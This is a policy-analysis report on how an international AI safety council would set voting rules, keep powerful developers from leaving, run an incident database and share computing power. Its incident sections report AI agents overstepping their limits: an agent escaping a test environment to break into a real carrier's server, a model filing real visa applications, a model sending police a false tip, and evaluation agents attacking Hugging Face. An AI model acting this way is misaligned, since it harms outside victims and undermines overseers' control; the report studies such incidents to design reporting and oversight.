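A can escape the example council's decisions by leaving, however well the council measures its members' judgment. Supporters of vetoes and weighted votes fear that equal votes would drive A away. Whether they are right depends mainly on what A would lose by leaving.

### When an outvoted member complies

Nobody can force a sovereign government to comply with a vote, so Maggi and Morelli's (2006) *Self-Enforcing Voting in International Organizations* drops the assumption, made in most voting models, that everyone obeys the result. In their model, an outvoted member compares what it would gain by defying the decision with the future cooperation it would lose. A majority rule lasts only if outvoted members prefer to comply.

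Suppose member A gains 10 units each period from shared testing. The other members vote to make A hand over technical records and will expel it if it refuses. A would lose 30 units, once, by complying. A's discount factor, d, is the value it puts today on one unit next period. If d is 0.9, next period's 10 units are worth 9 now. All of A's future gains are worth 10d + 10d² + 10d³ + … = 10d/(1 − d). A complies if this is at least 30, which is true when d is at least 0.75.

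The discount factor reflects both a member's patience and the chance that it will still be there next period, as Maggi and Morelli (2003) note in a working-paper version of the article. Suppose A values next year at 95 per cent of this year but sees a 20 per cent chance that the council will collapse first. Its discount factor is 0.95 × 0.8, or 0.76, and it just complies. If it puts the chance of collapse at 25 per cent, d falls to 0.71 and it refuses, so doubts about the council's survival can help cause its collapse.

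Under unanimity, A would veto the order. Maggi and Morelli show that when members care too little about the future to sustain the best majority rule, unanimity is the best rule left. In their model, a threshold between the two doesn't help, because an outvoted member still gains just as much by refusing. But the model treats members as alike when they choose the rule. Here, A expects to be in the minority more often than U does, so a higher threshold could make membership more valuable to A and refusal less tempting.

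Compensation can also help. If the other members paid half of A's 30 units, a discount factor of only 0.6 would be enough for A to comply. But a member that privately favours a decision may vote against it in the hope of a payment.

Whether a member complies also depends on the stakes. With a discount factor of 0.6 and no compensation, A would comply with a decision if A lost at most 15 units, and defy it if A lost more. Maggi and Morelli conclude that, for members with intermediate discount factors, the best arrangement is majority rule for low-stakes decisions and unanimity for high-stakes ones. This supports using different rules for different decisions even if bargaining takes no time or effort.

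Unlike ordering A to hand something over, publishing a bad result doesn't require A's help. Once the council has the result, A can't avoid the 30-unit loss by leaving. It should leave only if it expects later losses to exceed later gains, which means a loss of this size more than once in three periods. But A could predict a bad result from its own tests and withhold the model. The council is therefore more likely to lose A's cooperation before a test than after a vote, so the charter should require A to submit every model that meets a fixed description.

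### What A could do alone

A's outside option is what it would get if it left. If A's own laboratory could provide 4 of the 10 units, membership would add only 6. The table gives the lowest discount factor at which A would still accept the 30-unit loss. That factor is 30/(30 + g), where g is A's net gain from membership each period.

| A's situation | Net gain each period | Lowest discount factor |
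|---|---|---|
| No alternative to the council | 10 | 0.75 |
| Its own testing is worth 4 | 6 | 0.83 |
| Its own testing is worth 8 | 2 | 0.94 |
| It expects another 30-unit loss one period in five | 4 | 0.88 |
| Customers insist on membership, which is worth 20 more | 30 | 0.50 |

C is in a much weaker position. If it also gains 10 units a period, has no alternative and loses 2 units in a vote, it complies even if its discount factor is as low as 0.17, so the others can outvote it with little risk that it will leave.

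At the end of the working paper, Maggi and Morelli suggest that powerful members may need a veto when weaker ones do not, because expulsion hurts powerful members less. This is an initial intuition that they do not prove, but it is probably still the best theoretical argument for giving A special treatment. That treatment would reward A for being able to leave, rather than for paying or knowing more. It would also give A a reason to exaggerate the value of its own testing. If A claimed 8 units when the real value was 4, the council couldn't easily check.

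Expulsion may not be a believable threat either. Maggi and Morelli argue that the remaining members would lose only modestly by expelling one member, but expelling A would cost this council two fifths of its budget, so A might reasonably expect to be forgiven. The others would lose less by publicly listing A's models as untested, so A is more likely to believe they would do it.

### The International Seabed Authority

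The historical record gives only limited support to Forethought's tentative view that the United States has stayed out of the International Seabed Authority because the Authority refused to weight votes.

In 1982 the Reagan administration rejected the deep-sea mining rules in the United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea. It wanted more influence over the International Seabed Authority's decisions, but it also objected to the rules themselves, which limited production, required mining companies to transfer technology, and allowed later amendments to bind the United States without its consent.

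Governments rewrote the rules in 1994, dropping the production limits and compulsory transfers and guaranteeing the United States a seat on the Authority's 36-member Council if it joined. They also divided the Council into four chambers: large consumers of the minerals, large investors in seabed mining, major exporters, and developing countries. Under the 1994 agreement, an important decision needs two thirds of the Council and fails if a majority in any chamber votes against it. The consumers' chamber has four members, so the United States would need two allies there to block a decision. Forethought describes a slightly stricter rule, in which a decision needs two thirds of the Council and a majority of each chamber.

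This satisfied the Clinton administration, which signed the agreement and sent it to the Senate in 1994. The full Senate has never voted on it. Opponents object to paying royalties to an international body and submitting to compulsory dispute settlement. They also argue that customary international law already gives the United States the convention's navigation rights, so it can get much of the treaty's benefit without joining. In April 2025 President Trump ordered officials to speed up seabed mining licences under a 1980 American law, which bypasses the Authority.

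After substantial concessions, an American government therefore accepted a body in which other countries could outvote it. Because the voting rules and the mining rules changed together, nobody can tell which change mattered more. The Senate's role is also a warning for the example council, since A's negotiators could accept a charter that A's directors later reject.

### From GATT to the WTO

Powerful members can also leave because other members can too easily refuse new obligations. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) required unanimity to change its basic rules. Amendments to other articles required two thirds and bound only the countries that accepted them, so a country could refuse new obligations and keep its existing access to other members' markets.

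In the GATT trade negotiations of 1986 to 1994, the United States and the European Community wanted new rules on services and intellectual property, which many developing countries resisted. The negotiators put almost everything into a single package under a new body, the WTO. The United States and the European Community then withdrew from the old GATT agreement, which ended their duty to give its trade benefits to countries that stayed in it. Most of GATT's 128 members soon joined the WTO.

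The United States and the European Community had not been outvoted. They left to escape a system in which other members could refuse changes, although the WTO then kept consensus for its own decisions. Giving every member a veto therefore does not guarantee that the strongest members will stay.

A and B could do the same. Suppose the council is worth 10 units a period to C with the developers and 1 without them. If A and B founded a rival body that offered C 4 units, C would follow them, even though it preferred the original council. The threat to leave might be enough to change the charter. That threat would be weaker if G's country required developers to submit their models to the original council, just as GATT members would have had less to fear if the Americans and Europeans had needed their markets more.

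### Voluntary commitments by AI companies

Trump and six executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (now part of SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. Under the accord, according to Mondaq, each company should monitor its models, have an internal team check the controls, hire an outside auditor, and have an independent board committee oversee the results. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. The one-page accord is voluntary and has no penalties or supervising agency, though it allows for later legislation.

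Mark Zuckerberg of Meta had the idea for the accord and circulated the draft, according to *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026). Less than a week earlier, ETV Bharat had reported that Zuckerberg rejected industry-wide coordination on safety and wanted each company to take responsibility for its own products. Under the accord, each company does that, and no company can outvote another.

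Meta's signature is some evidence that a reluctant developer will accept commitments if it keeps control, but these commitments required little new action. The Associated Press article *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* notes that the companies were already taking some of the steps or had previously promised them.

Even on these terms, some companies stayed out. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* lists Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Amazon's founder Jeff Bezos among those who attended the meeting but didn't sign. Microsoft doesn't seem to object to voluntary promises in general. Stanciuc's (2026) *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* reports that in November it signed the Paris Call for AI Safety, which includes a promise of shutdown mechanisms, with OpenAI, Anthropic and the French developer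 Mistral.

On 3 December the six signatories met the administration's AI task force and agreed on deadlines, according to CNA (2026). By 31 December they are to form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a process for monitoring their models. By 31 January 2027 they are to have minimum standards for internal controls, and will "aim to" have the board committees meet to review compliance. If a company misses a deadline, the others have no agreed way to respond.

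xAI signed the accord but was the only major frontier developer outside the Frontier Model Forum in July 2026, according to TechCentral, whose description leaves out the leading Chinese developers. Frontier Model Forum's *Membership* asks applicants to show that their safety reviews can delay or stop a release, and to fund the Forum for at least three years. xAI might dislike those conditions, the cost or the company of its rivals. Since the Forum's published governance doesn't include a voting rule, xAI's absence says little about whether developers fear losing votes.

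### Chinese developers

Chinese developers have not joined the American-led plans either. Demis Hassabis wants his proposed standards body to cover every frontier model sold in the United States, wherever it was developed. TechCentral calls China the plan's clearest gap, because Hassabis does not explain how an American body would make companies such as DeepSeek and Zhipu AI submit their models. Zhipu's founder, Tang Jie, argues that security comes from broad access to the technology and has released the company's latest model openly.

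In August 2026 the White House agreed on a separate, unpublished framework with leading American companies that lets the government review models before release. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the framework appears to leave out open-weight models, which anyone can download. It would therefore miss the Chinese releases that most worry Washington, which come from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI.

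An equal vote would probably do little to attract these companies. If a Chinese developer could get 9 of the 10 units of benefit by testing at home, it would need a discount factor of about 0.97 to accept a 30-unit loss. A veto would remove the risk of that loss, but the developer might still distrust a body that answers to the American government, and the Chinese government might forbid it to join.

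An agreement between governments might have a better chance. China, Russia and the United States all belong to ITER, which requires unanimity for its most important decisions, though they are building a reactor together rather than testing one another's products.

### What could hold members in

A legal duty to belong is the strongest way to keep members from leaving. American brokerage firms that deal with the public generally have to belong to FINRA, so a firm that loses a vote can't leave and carry on as before. A law requiring frontier developers to submit to the council's tests would have a similar effect within one country, though A could still move some work abroad or lobby to repeal the law.

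Market access can discourage members from leaving, even across borders. If A had to pass the council's tests to sell in a large market, leaving would cost it those sales. This deterrent is weaker for a developer that releases its models openly, because nobody can recall a model once people have copied it. TechCentral cites Tom Wheeler, a former head of the American communications regulator, who argues that international bodies such as the Basel banking committee succeeded because countries faced real penalties for not complying.

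Customers could create similar pressure without a law. Nolan reports that some companies making open models fear the August framework will push customers towards "government-approved" closed ones. If that happened, membership might be valuable even if the tests were poor, and a council that tested only some kinds of model could harm the competitors it left out.

Insurers and government buyers could also reward membership. If an insurer charged A 5 units more per period for being outside the council, A's gain from staying would rise to 15, and it would accept the 30-unit loss with a discount factor of 0.67. But a developer as rich as A might do without insurance. Governments could refuse to buy untested models, though one that badly needed A's model might make an exception. Both ideas seem promising for smaller developers, but they have less of a track record than legal duties.

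Reputation is probably the weakest incentive to stay, because a company can leave quietly or give a respectable reason. Hassabis expects developers to see being tested as prestigious, but a bad result may take that prestige away. After the 2024 American election, FedScoop asked 16 companies whether they would keep the voluntary safety commitments they had made under President Biden. Only some explicitly said they would, and Anthropic and Microsoft declined to comment, according to FedScoop's *Where Biden’s voluntary AI commitments go from here*. The companies that didn't confirm their commitments hadn't necessarily dropped them, but those commitments are harder to rely on.

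The council could create its own leverage over A by taking a deposit. If A deposited 20 units that it would forfeit for not complying, refusing would save it a net 10 units instead of 30, and a discount factor of 0.5 would be enough for A to comply. A might refuse to pay the deposit, but the founders would then learn early how firm its commitment was.

Anything that strongly discourages A from leaving also lets the majority take more from it. With a discount factor of 0.75, A would accept a loss of up to 30 units when membership is worth 10 a period, and up to 90 when the market raises the value of membership to 30. The United States stayed in Intelsat after losing its veto, but Intelsat did not judge American products. If the law or the market prevents A from leaving, the charter should cap the cost of the council's orders and let A appeal to an outside tribunal.

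### Bodies that never formed

The historical record understates how often voting rules keep powerful parties away, because it consists mostly of bodies that those parties agreed to found. Blake and Payton's data on 266 organisations, for example, exclude any proposed organisation that the other governments gave up on after one refused to join.

Suppose founders propose 50 bodies with equal votes and 50 with weighted votes. Thirty of the first group and 10 of the second never form because a powerful party refuses to join. That leaves 20 bodies with equal votes and 40 with weighted votes, and one in ten of each group later loses its most powerful member. A researcher who studied only the bodies that formed would find the same rate of departure under both rules, even though equal votes had tripled the number of refusals.

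Bluffs leave little evidence too. If a company threatens to stay out and the founders give it a veto, nobody learns whether it would have joined without one. Companies also have reasons to keep failed negotiations private.

Better evidence would have to come from the negotiations. The companies planning the Standards Authority for Frontier AI could publish the voting rules they considered, which developers rejected each one, and what else those developers asked for. If Meta refused a majority rule but accepted the same terms with a veto, that would be direct evidence that the voting rule affected its decision. If it refused both, the founders would have no reason to offer it a veto.

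## Who decides what enters an AI incident database and what is published?

A developer that dislikes the council's decisions can stay a member, pay its fees and stop telling the other members about its accidents. This is a bigger problem for an incident database than for a testing facility, because U can rerun a test but can't record an accident it never heard about.

Suppose U sets up a copy of a company's network, and A uses it to test a new agent's hacking skills. Because of a mistake in the set-up, the agent reaches the internet and breaks into a real parcel carrier's server. It reads some customers' addresses but changes nothing. A's staff notice nine days later. The council then has to make six decisions.

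| Decision | Who gains from delay | What a veto for A would do |
|---|---|---|
| Is it an incident? | A, because no deadline starts | Keep the event out of the database |
| How serious is it? | A, if serious incidents have stricter deadlines | Leave the event without a rating |
| Who gets a warning? | A, and any criminal who finds the same weakness | Leave the carrier unaware |
| Who investigates? | A and U, if old records expire | Leave A to investigate itself |
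| What does the council publish? | A and U, and B if its agents have the same fault | Keep the lessons from the public |
| Who may correct the entry? | Whoever likes the current version | Preserve errors that favour A |

### Does the event count?

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) counts both harmful events and near misses as AI incidents, but reports that no consensus definition had emerged by July 2025. The definitions used by the OECD and the EU's AI Act require harm to people, rights, property or the environment, according to *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024). Under these definitions, A could argue that reading a few addresses was not an incident because it harmed nobody.

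American federal guidance from October 2026 avoids that argument because it defines a "control incident" by what the agent did, as *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) explains. The agent must have taken significant, uninstructed actions that compromised its operator's controls, whether or not they affected anyone outside the company. The definition excludes actions directed by an attacker, for example through instructions hidden in a web page.

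Hoefer applies it to an Anthropic model that was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form. When the practice copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August. The department processed none of them, so a definition that required harm might well have excluded the case, even though it looks like a control incident.

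A might also object that it had told the agent to break into a server and the agent merely picked the wrong one. That excuse would fail under the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), which a coalition of more than 120 organisations proposed in August 2026. According to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026), the draft requires members to report unauthorised access to an outside system even if the agent believed it was in a simulation.

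Someone has to decide whether an event meets the definition. If entry needed consensus, A could keep the event out by objecting, and if votes were weighted by funding, A and B could together vote it out. The council should let any one member, victim or employee enter a provisional record. B might then file trivial complaints about A, but an editor can relabel those later, while nobody can learn from an event that was never recorded.

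### The editors of the AI Incident Database

The public AI Incident Database invites people to submit an event even if they are unsure whether it qualifies. Two incident editors, Daniel Atherton and Sean McGregor, decide on the submissions. Paeth and colleagues, who include both editors, give the working definition as an "alleged harm or near harm event" in which an AI system is implicated. An autonomous car running a red light therefore counts, even if it hits nobody. Dangers that have not yet led to any such event are classed separately as "issues".

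The non-profit behind the database has three voting board members: Patrick Hall, who teaches machine learning at George Washington University; Heather Frase, who runs the testing firm Veraitech; and Kristian Hammond, a computer scientist at Northwestern University. Its public description doesn't include a voting rule for the board. The editors make the everyday decisions about what goes into the database.

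Atherton, the lead editor, is also the main submitter. The database credits Atherton with 902 new incidents, compared with 156 from anonymous contributors and 93 from Khoa Lam, the next named person. Including reports added to existing incidents, Atherton has made 3,336 contributions and Lam 417. This is probably because few people do this work, not because Atherton wants to control the record. But events that Atherton overlooks are more likely to be missing from the database, and Atherton would be hard to replace.

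None of the voting members currently works for a frontier developer, but the database depends on one group of institutions. The Digital Safety Research Institute, part of the product-safety organisation UL, gives it substantial support, including the work of four engineers. The database's website lists McGregor as a director of the institute, and UL funded a research centre that Hammond founded. UL has less reason than A to hide AI accidents, but the database would be safer with several independent backers.

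Developers can't veto entries, because the database doesn't need their consent. But the Federation of American Scientists notes that this database and the OECD's monitor primarily collect incidents that the media have already reported. If neither A nor the carrier told anyone about the break-in, it would probably never appear in the database.

### How serious is it?

The database's editors have found it difficult even to count incidents. Paeth and colleagues discuss the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. The scandal has no clear start or end, and an editor could record it as one incident or as one for each family. The same problem arises when a chatbot with millions of users makes a rare error that harms thousands of people in similar ways.

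How events are grouped into incidents affects their severity ratings. Suppose the charter calls an incident serious if it affects at least 1,000 people, and A's chatbot gives the same dangerous medical advice to 5,000. If A can file this as ten incidents of 500 people each, none counts as serious. The editors should therefore group events with a common cause before anyone rates them. The AI Incident Database proposed something similar, treating events with the same causes, similar harms and the same systems as "variants" of one incident.

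The council could then have each member rate the incident from 1 to 5 and use the median, the middle rating. Suppose A and B give it 2, G gives it 3, U gives it 4 and C gives it 5. The average is 3.2 and the median is 3. If A and B both cut their ratings to 1, the average falls to 2.8 but the median stays at 3. No member can pull the median towards its own view by exaggerating, though three members acting together can set it. A member that misses the deadline should lose its right to rate the incident, so that A can't delay the result by staying silent.

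Rating incidents also takes work. When Paeth and colleagues wrote, the database held more than 750 incidents, but only 214 had been classified by type of harm and 188 by technical cause. The scheme for technical causes separates known causes from likely or possible ones. The council could label severity the same way, so that uncertainty about what the agent read at the carrier wouldn't delay a first rating.

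### Who hears about it first?

The carrier should hear before the council votes on anything. It may need to change passwords or warn its customers, and it gains nothing from the members' debate about definitions. The SAFE draft has these deadlines, according to Axios:

- members notify affected organisations as soon as possible;
- they send SAFE a confidential first report within four business days;
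- they publish preliminary facts within 30 days, "when appropriate";
- they provide an update on repairs within 90 days.

The words "when appropriate" could make the third deadline ineffective if A decides what is appropriate. A deadline also has little effect until someone notices the incident. In July 2026 an Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. Hoefer reports that Anthropic detected it in late September and told the police in early October. Most of the delay came before detection, so a rule that allowed four days from detection would barely have shortened it. Such a rule would also reward a developer for looking less carefully. Every entry should therefore give the dates of the event, its detection and the first warning, so that readers can see which developers are slow to notice incidents.

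Sometimes the victim of an AI incident notices it first. On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, disclosed that an autonomous agent had carried out an entire attack on its systems. Five days later, OpenAI revealed that the attackers were its own agents, running on GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model during an internal evaluation (Arnold and Llerena, 2026, *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*). Until then, the public knew about the breach but not whose agents had caused it.

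GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief by Zaheed Kara, recommends more reliable ways to trace an agent to its developer. If A's agents carried a traceable identifier, the parcel carrier could call A directly, and A would gain much less by staying silent.

### Who investigates?

The Hugging Face breach exposed gaps in Californian and EU law. Californian officials said that it did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting. OpenAI notified the EU authorities, but EU rules don't require an independent investigation or require developers to share the lessons routinely with the rest of the industry. GovAI concludes that a future incident could reveal an important safety failure without anyone having to report it or tell other developers what went wrong. But Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, considers the AI Act sufficient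 to deal with rogue AI systems, according to CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI*.

METR and Redwood investigated the breach with OpenAI's permission. GovAI says that such voluntary investigations produced concrete lessons, but that their limited scope left important questions unanswered. It wants independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses, including those that happen during training, testing and internal use. It also wants developers to produce a repair plan and regulators to check that they carry it out.

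In the parcel case, both A and U are interested parties because either the agent or the test environment may be to blame. Campus Technology's *Open Secure AI Alliance Moves to Linux Foundation* reports that SAFE's proposed reviews would cover whether a partner, such as a testing or cloud company, had invalidated controls that a developer assumed were in place. Both A and U should therefore recuse themselves, even though U sells no AI product.

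That leaves B, G and C to decide whether to open an investigation. Suppose B always votes no because it wants the same leniency later, while G and C are each right 70 per cent of the time. If two votes are needed, the council opens an investigation in only 49 per cent of the cases that need one. If one vote is enough, the figure rises to 91 per cent, but the council also investigates 51 per cent of the cases that don't need it. One vote is better if the first stage is a brief check of the records by a standing outside investigator, who can close weak cases.

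The records must still exist when the investigator is chosen. If a member deletes its logs after 30 days and the members take 45 days to choose an investigator, the logs will be gone before the investigation starts. The duty to preserve evidence should therefore start automatically with the provisional entry. The SAFE draft covers the instructions the agent received, a trace of its actions, the tools it used and its permissions. Justin Boitano of the chipmaker Nvidia compared the software that runs an agent to an aircraft's flight recorder, because it can monitor everything the agent does.

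### Confidential reports

Boitano told Axios that SAFE was modelled on NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, which grew out of a failure to share information about a near miss. In 1974 a United Airlines crew approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, narrowly avoided hitting a mountain. United warned only its own pilots, and six weeks later a TWA airliner hit the same mountain on the same approach, killing all 92 people on board.

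The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting programme, but pilots had good reason not to confess to the agency that punishes them. In 1976 NASA took over receiving the reports. NASA can't fine a pilot or suspend a licence, and it removes identifying details before it shares a report. The FAA generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reported it to NASA within ten days. The protection doesn't cover accidents or crimes.

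NASA's analysts decide what to do with a report, so no airline has a vote or a veto. The example council couldn't copy this just by promising confidentiality, because G may represent the government that regulates A. An outside keeper would have to receive the reports and remove names before G saw them. But anonymity is much weaker with two developers than with thousands of pilots, because B would know that any report it didn't write came from A.

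SAFE has adopted only part of NASA's arrangement. Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) promises confidential reports and analysis without blame, but Axios notes that the draft has no formal "safe harbor", a legal protection for companies that disclose damaging details. The coalition is relying on cybersecurity companies' existing habit of sharing threat information. Nvidia's Julien Soriano said there had been "very little pushback", but no one had yet had to file a report, and Nvidia would lose less from an embarrassing report about an agent than the agent's developer would.

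The proposed exchange would still collect information that the AI Incident Database rarely gets. Jacob Krell, a security specialist quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*, expects near misses to be the most valuable, because an agent that tests a boundary and fails doesn't make the news. The Frontier Model Forum's exchange might contain such cases too, but Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) notes that the details of its use are unclear.

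### Who would control SAFE's findings?

The Open Secure AI Alliance, the coalition behind SAFE, began as an Nvidia initiative in July 2026 and moved to the Linux Foundation in September. Contributors from Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, Nvidia and Red Hat helped write the draft. Membership would be open to developers, their customers, researchers and critical infrastructure operators, among others. Axios reports that government agencies could join as "non-controlling observers".

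The Open Secure AI Alliance's *AI security has to be built in the open* still lists SAFE as a request for comments, and the exchange can't yet receive reports. The Linux Foundation's summary calls for independent governance, with no single vendor or industry segment controlling the findings, but doesn't give a voting rule that would achieve this.

No voting rule can satisfy the principle if the example council has only two segments, the developers and everyone else. Either the developers can block a finding, which gives them control over what the council can find, or they can't, and the others control the findings because they can adopt one without the developers.

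The council could prevent any segment from adopting or blocking a finding alone by using three segments and requiring the support of any two. A and B could form one segment, G another, and U and C the third. SAFE's founders could do the same with developers, customers and independent researchers, but they would have to decide where to put a company such as Nvidia, which makes chips, builds models and sells to most of the other members.

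### Corrections and the CVE list

The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) list, which inspired the AI Incident Database, gives each known software flaw a single identifier. MITRE, an American non-profit, runs the programme with government money. Many software companies assign the identifiers for flaws in their own products. A company can delay an entry by rejecting a researcher's report, but it has no final veto because the researcher can appeal to a higher authority within the programme.

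If someone disputes an entry, the programme can mark it as disputed and leave it on the list. This rule works well in the parcel case. Suppose A objects that the entry accuses its agent of stealing the addresses, when the agent only read them. A would benefit from prolonging the dispute if the entry were taken down in the meantime, and A's critics would benefit if it stayed up unchanged. The editor should keep the entry up with a "disputed" label and A's reply next to it, decide the dispute within two weeks, and preserve the old wording so that readers can see what changed.

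Krell argues that AI agent failures don't fit the existing system for software flaws, because they often have no patch and may not recur in the same form. The CVE list is therefore a better model for handling disputes than for deciding what to record.

In April 2025 MITRE, which runs the CVE list of software vulnerabilities, told the programme's board that its government contract would expire the next day. The government extended the contract for 11 months at the last moment. By then, some board members had announced a foundation to make the programme less dependent on a single government, and the EU opened its own vulnerability database the following month. If several lists had replaced the original, the same flaw might have had several names. A board's voting rule offers little protection when one funder can close the list by letting a contract lapse, so an incident database should hold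 at least a year's costs in reserve.

### Proposals from autumn 2026

On 13 October, about 400 scientists from 34 countries, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, called for an international body to keep a registry of significant security incidents. CNA reports that they want it to become public "eventually", which leaves the most contentious decision, when to publish, for later. A government or company that wanted secrecy could therefore accept the proposal and keep arguing that it was too early to publish.

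They also disagree with other researchers about what such a registry would show. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio and did not sign the letter, argues that the recent incidents are mainly engineering failures. The letter supports part of this view, describing some breaches as "an irresponsible lapse in standard cybersecurity practices", according to *Over 400 Scientists Call For International Oversight Of Cyber-Capable AI*. A registry that recorded the agent's behaviour separately from the weakness in its surroundings would be useful to both sides and would help the council judge between A and U.

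At an online meeting on 28 October with leaders from other countries and the European Commission, Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, proposed a more modest start. He suggested that interested countries agree on categories of incident and exchange information securely before considering a wider framework (AsiaOne, *PM Wong proposes international AI incident-reporting pilot to strengthen frontier AI safety*, 2026). Both developers and users of AI would contribute, because users encounter failures and near misses that existing reporting rules may not cover.

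Under Wong's proposal, small groups of willing countries would lead the work, so reluctant countries couldn't stop the others from starting. But the countries with the most important developers may stay out. As reported, the proposal doesn't specify who would settle a disagreement about a category or decide what to make public.

The Paris Call followed on 9 November. Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), a statement from the French president's office, affirms the signatories' "common responsibility" for building safe AI. The Call's public directory would hold the results of model evaluations, not incident reports. ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas* (2026) reports that signatories agreed to publish "non-sensitive" results in standard formats. They also promised to strengthen early warnings and reporting of incidents, and to study creating a mechanism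 for international cooperation on them.

If each developer decides for itself what is sensitive, A can keep a bad result out of the directory without a vote by calling it sensitive. The French announcement has no timetable or penalties, according to Libnanews (2026), and Stanciuc reports that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, thinks the call lacks enforcement power. The announcement's most useful promise for an incident database may be that governments will open confidential channels for whistleblowers. An employee of A could then report the parcel incident even if A's management wanted to keep it quiet.

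### Publication by default

Most of these plans leave a report private until someone decides to publish it. The council could instead make publication the default, as it would for test results under reverse consensus. An incident report would become public after 60 days unless four of the five members voted to withhold it, a slightly easier requirement than the consensus needed to withhold test results. A and B couldn't keep each other's reports secret without the votes of two of the other three members.

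The table shows the effect of the threshold if A and B always vote to withhold, and G, U and C independently judge whether publication would be dangerous and are each right 70 per cent of the time.

| Votes needed to withhold | Harmless report stays secret | Dangerous report stays secret |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 65.7% | 97.3% |
| 4 of 5 | 21.6% | 78.4% |
| 5 of 5 | 2.7% | 34.3% |

Requiring four votes looks like a reasonable compromise, but the council would still publish more than a fifth of the dangerous reports. So even when it publishes an account of what happened, it should hold back technical details that could help an attacker, as it would with test results.

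The main objection to a council publishing every report it receives is that companies will report less, perhaps very little, because a plaintiff or prosecutor could use a candid report against them.

This objection is stronger for some incidents than for others. Suppose A loses 10 units if it is publicly exposed, or 20 if it is exposed after hiding the incident. A gains 1 unit from the other members' advice. If the incident is published without A's name, A loses 2 units because some readers will guess that it was A, and the loss rises to 10 if outsiders later identify A. Outsiders have a 60 per cent chance of discovering an incident that affects another company, but a 10 per cent chance of discovering a near miss inside A. The table shows A's expected loss.

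| A's choice | Another company affected | Near miss inside A |
|---|---|---|
| Hide it | 12 | 2 |
| Report it; the council keeps it confidential | 5 | 0 |
| Report it; the council publishes it without A's name | 5.8 | 1.8 |
| Report it; the council publishes it with A's name | 9 | 9 |

Under every rule, A reports the break-in at the carrier, because it would probably become public anyway. A also reports a near miss if the council keeps the report confidential or leaves out A's name, though in the second case reporting is only slightly better for A than hiding it. If the council will name A, A hides the near miss. The figures are invented, but real incidents do differ in how likely they are to be discovered. Hugging Face disclosed the July breach before OpenAI did, whereas when an agent fails to escape from its test environment, there is no victim to disclose it.

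The council should therefore publish by default, with the developer's name, any incident that affects outsiders, and should publish near misses without names. B could easily identify A's reports, and outsiders could guess whose they were, so the keeper should combine near misses from several bodies and release them in batches. A small council may need an exchange like SAFE just to do this.

Naming developers might deter fewer reports if hiding an incident were riskier. With the figures above, A would report even a near miss under its own name if the chance of discovery rose above 45 per cent, which a trusted channel for whistleblowers might achieve. A penalty could have the same effect, but at a 10 per cent chance of discovery the extra loss from being caught would have to rise from 10 units to more than 80.

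GovAI recommends extending mandatory reporting to near misses and suggests piloting safe harbours to encourage candid, early reports. A safe harbour could stop a court from using A's report as evidence while still letting the carrier sue over the break-in. If it also blocked the carrier's claim, the carrier would have to bear its own losses so that others could learn from the incident.

The council could measure whether companies do report less. Suppose developers report 40 incidents in a year, victims, employees and outside researchers report 30, and 12 incidents appear on both lists. Developers have reported 12 of the 30 incidents that others found, or 40 per cent. If the two lists are independent, developers have probably reported about 40 per cent of all incidents, which would make the total about 100.

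Conspicuous incidents are more likely to appear on both lists, so the real reporting rate is probably lower than 40 per cent. The change from year to year would still be informative, as long as outsiders kept finding the same kinds of incident. If the rate fell to 25 per cent after the council began publishing names, that would be good evidence for the companies' objection, and the council should stop publishing them.

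## Who decides how shared computing power is used?

Five members can read the same incident report at once, but an hour of processor time that A uses is unavailable to everyone else, and an hour that nobody uses is lost. Suppose the example council has 100,000 accelerator-hours a year (an accelerator is a processor built for AI work). If the processors sit idle for 60 days while members argue about who gets the hours, the incident reports will still be there afterward, but the council will have lost about 16,400 hours, more than G's funding would buy it in a year.

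Large-scale testing also uses up hours quickly. A test with 2,000 tasks, each run 30 times to get a reliable average, takes 6,000 accelerator-hours if each run takes six minutes on one accelerator. The council could run only 16 such tests a year for all its members and their models.

### Who owns the processors

Epoch AI estimates from records of chip purchases that five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. According to its *Geopolitics of AI*, 72 per cent of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China.

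Even large sites differ greatly in capacity. In November 2026 Epoch AI estimated that Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, had 7 per cent of the capacity of the largest site, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* gives the Chinese site the equivalent of 81,000 H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, which implies nearly 1.2 million for Colossus 2. If the example council's 100,000 accelerator-hours were on H100s, Horinger could supply them in about 75 minutes and Colossus 2 in about five minutes.

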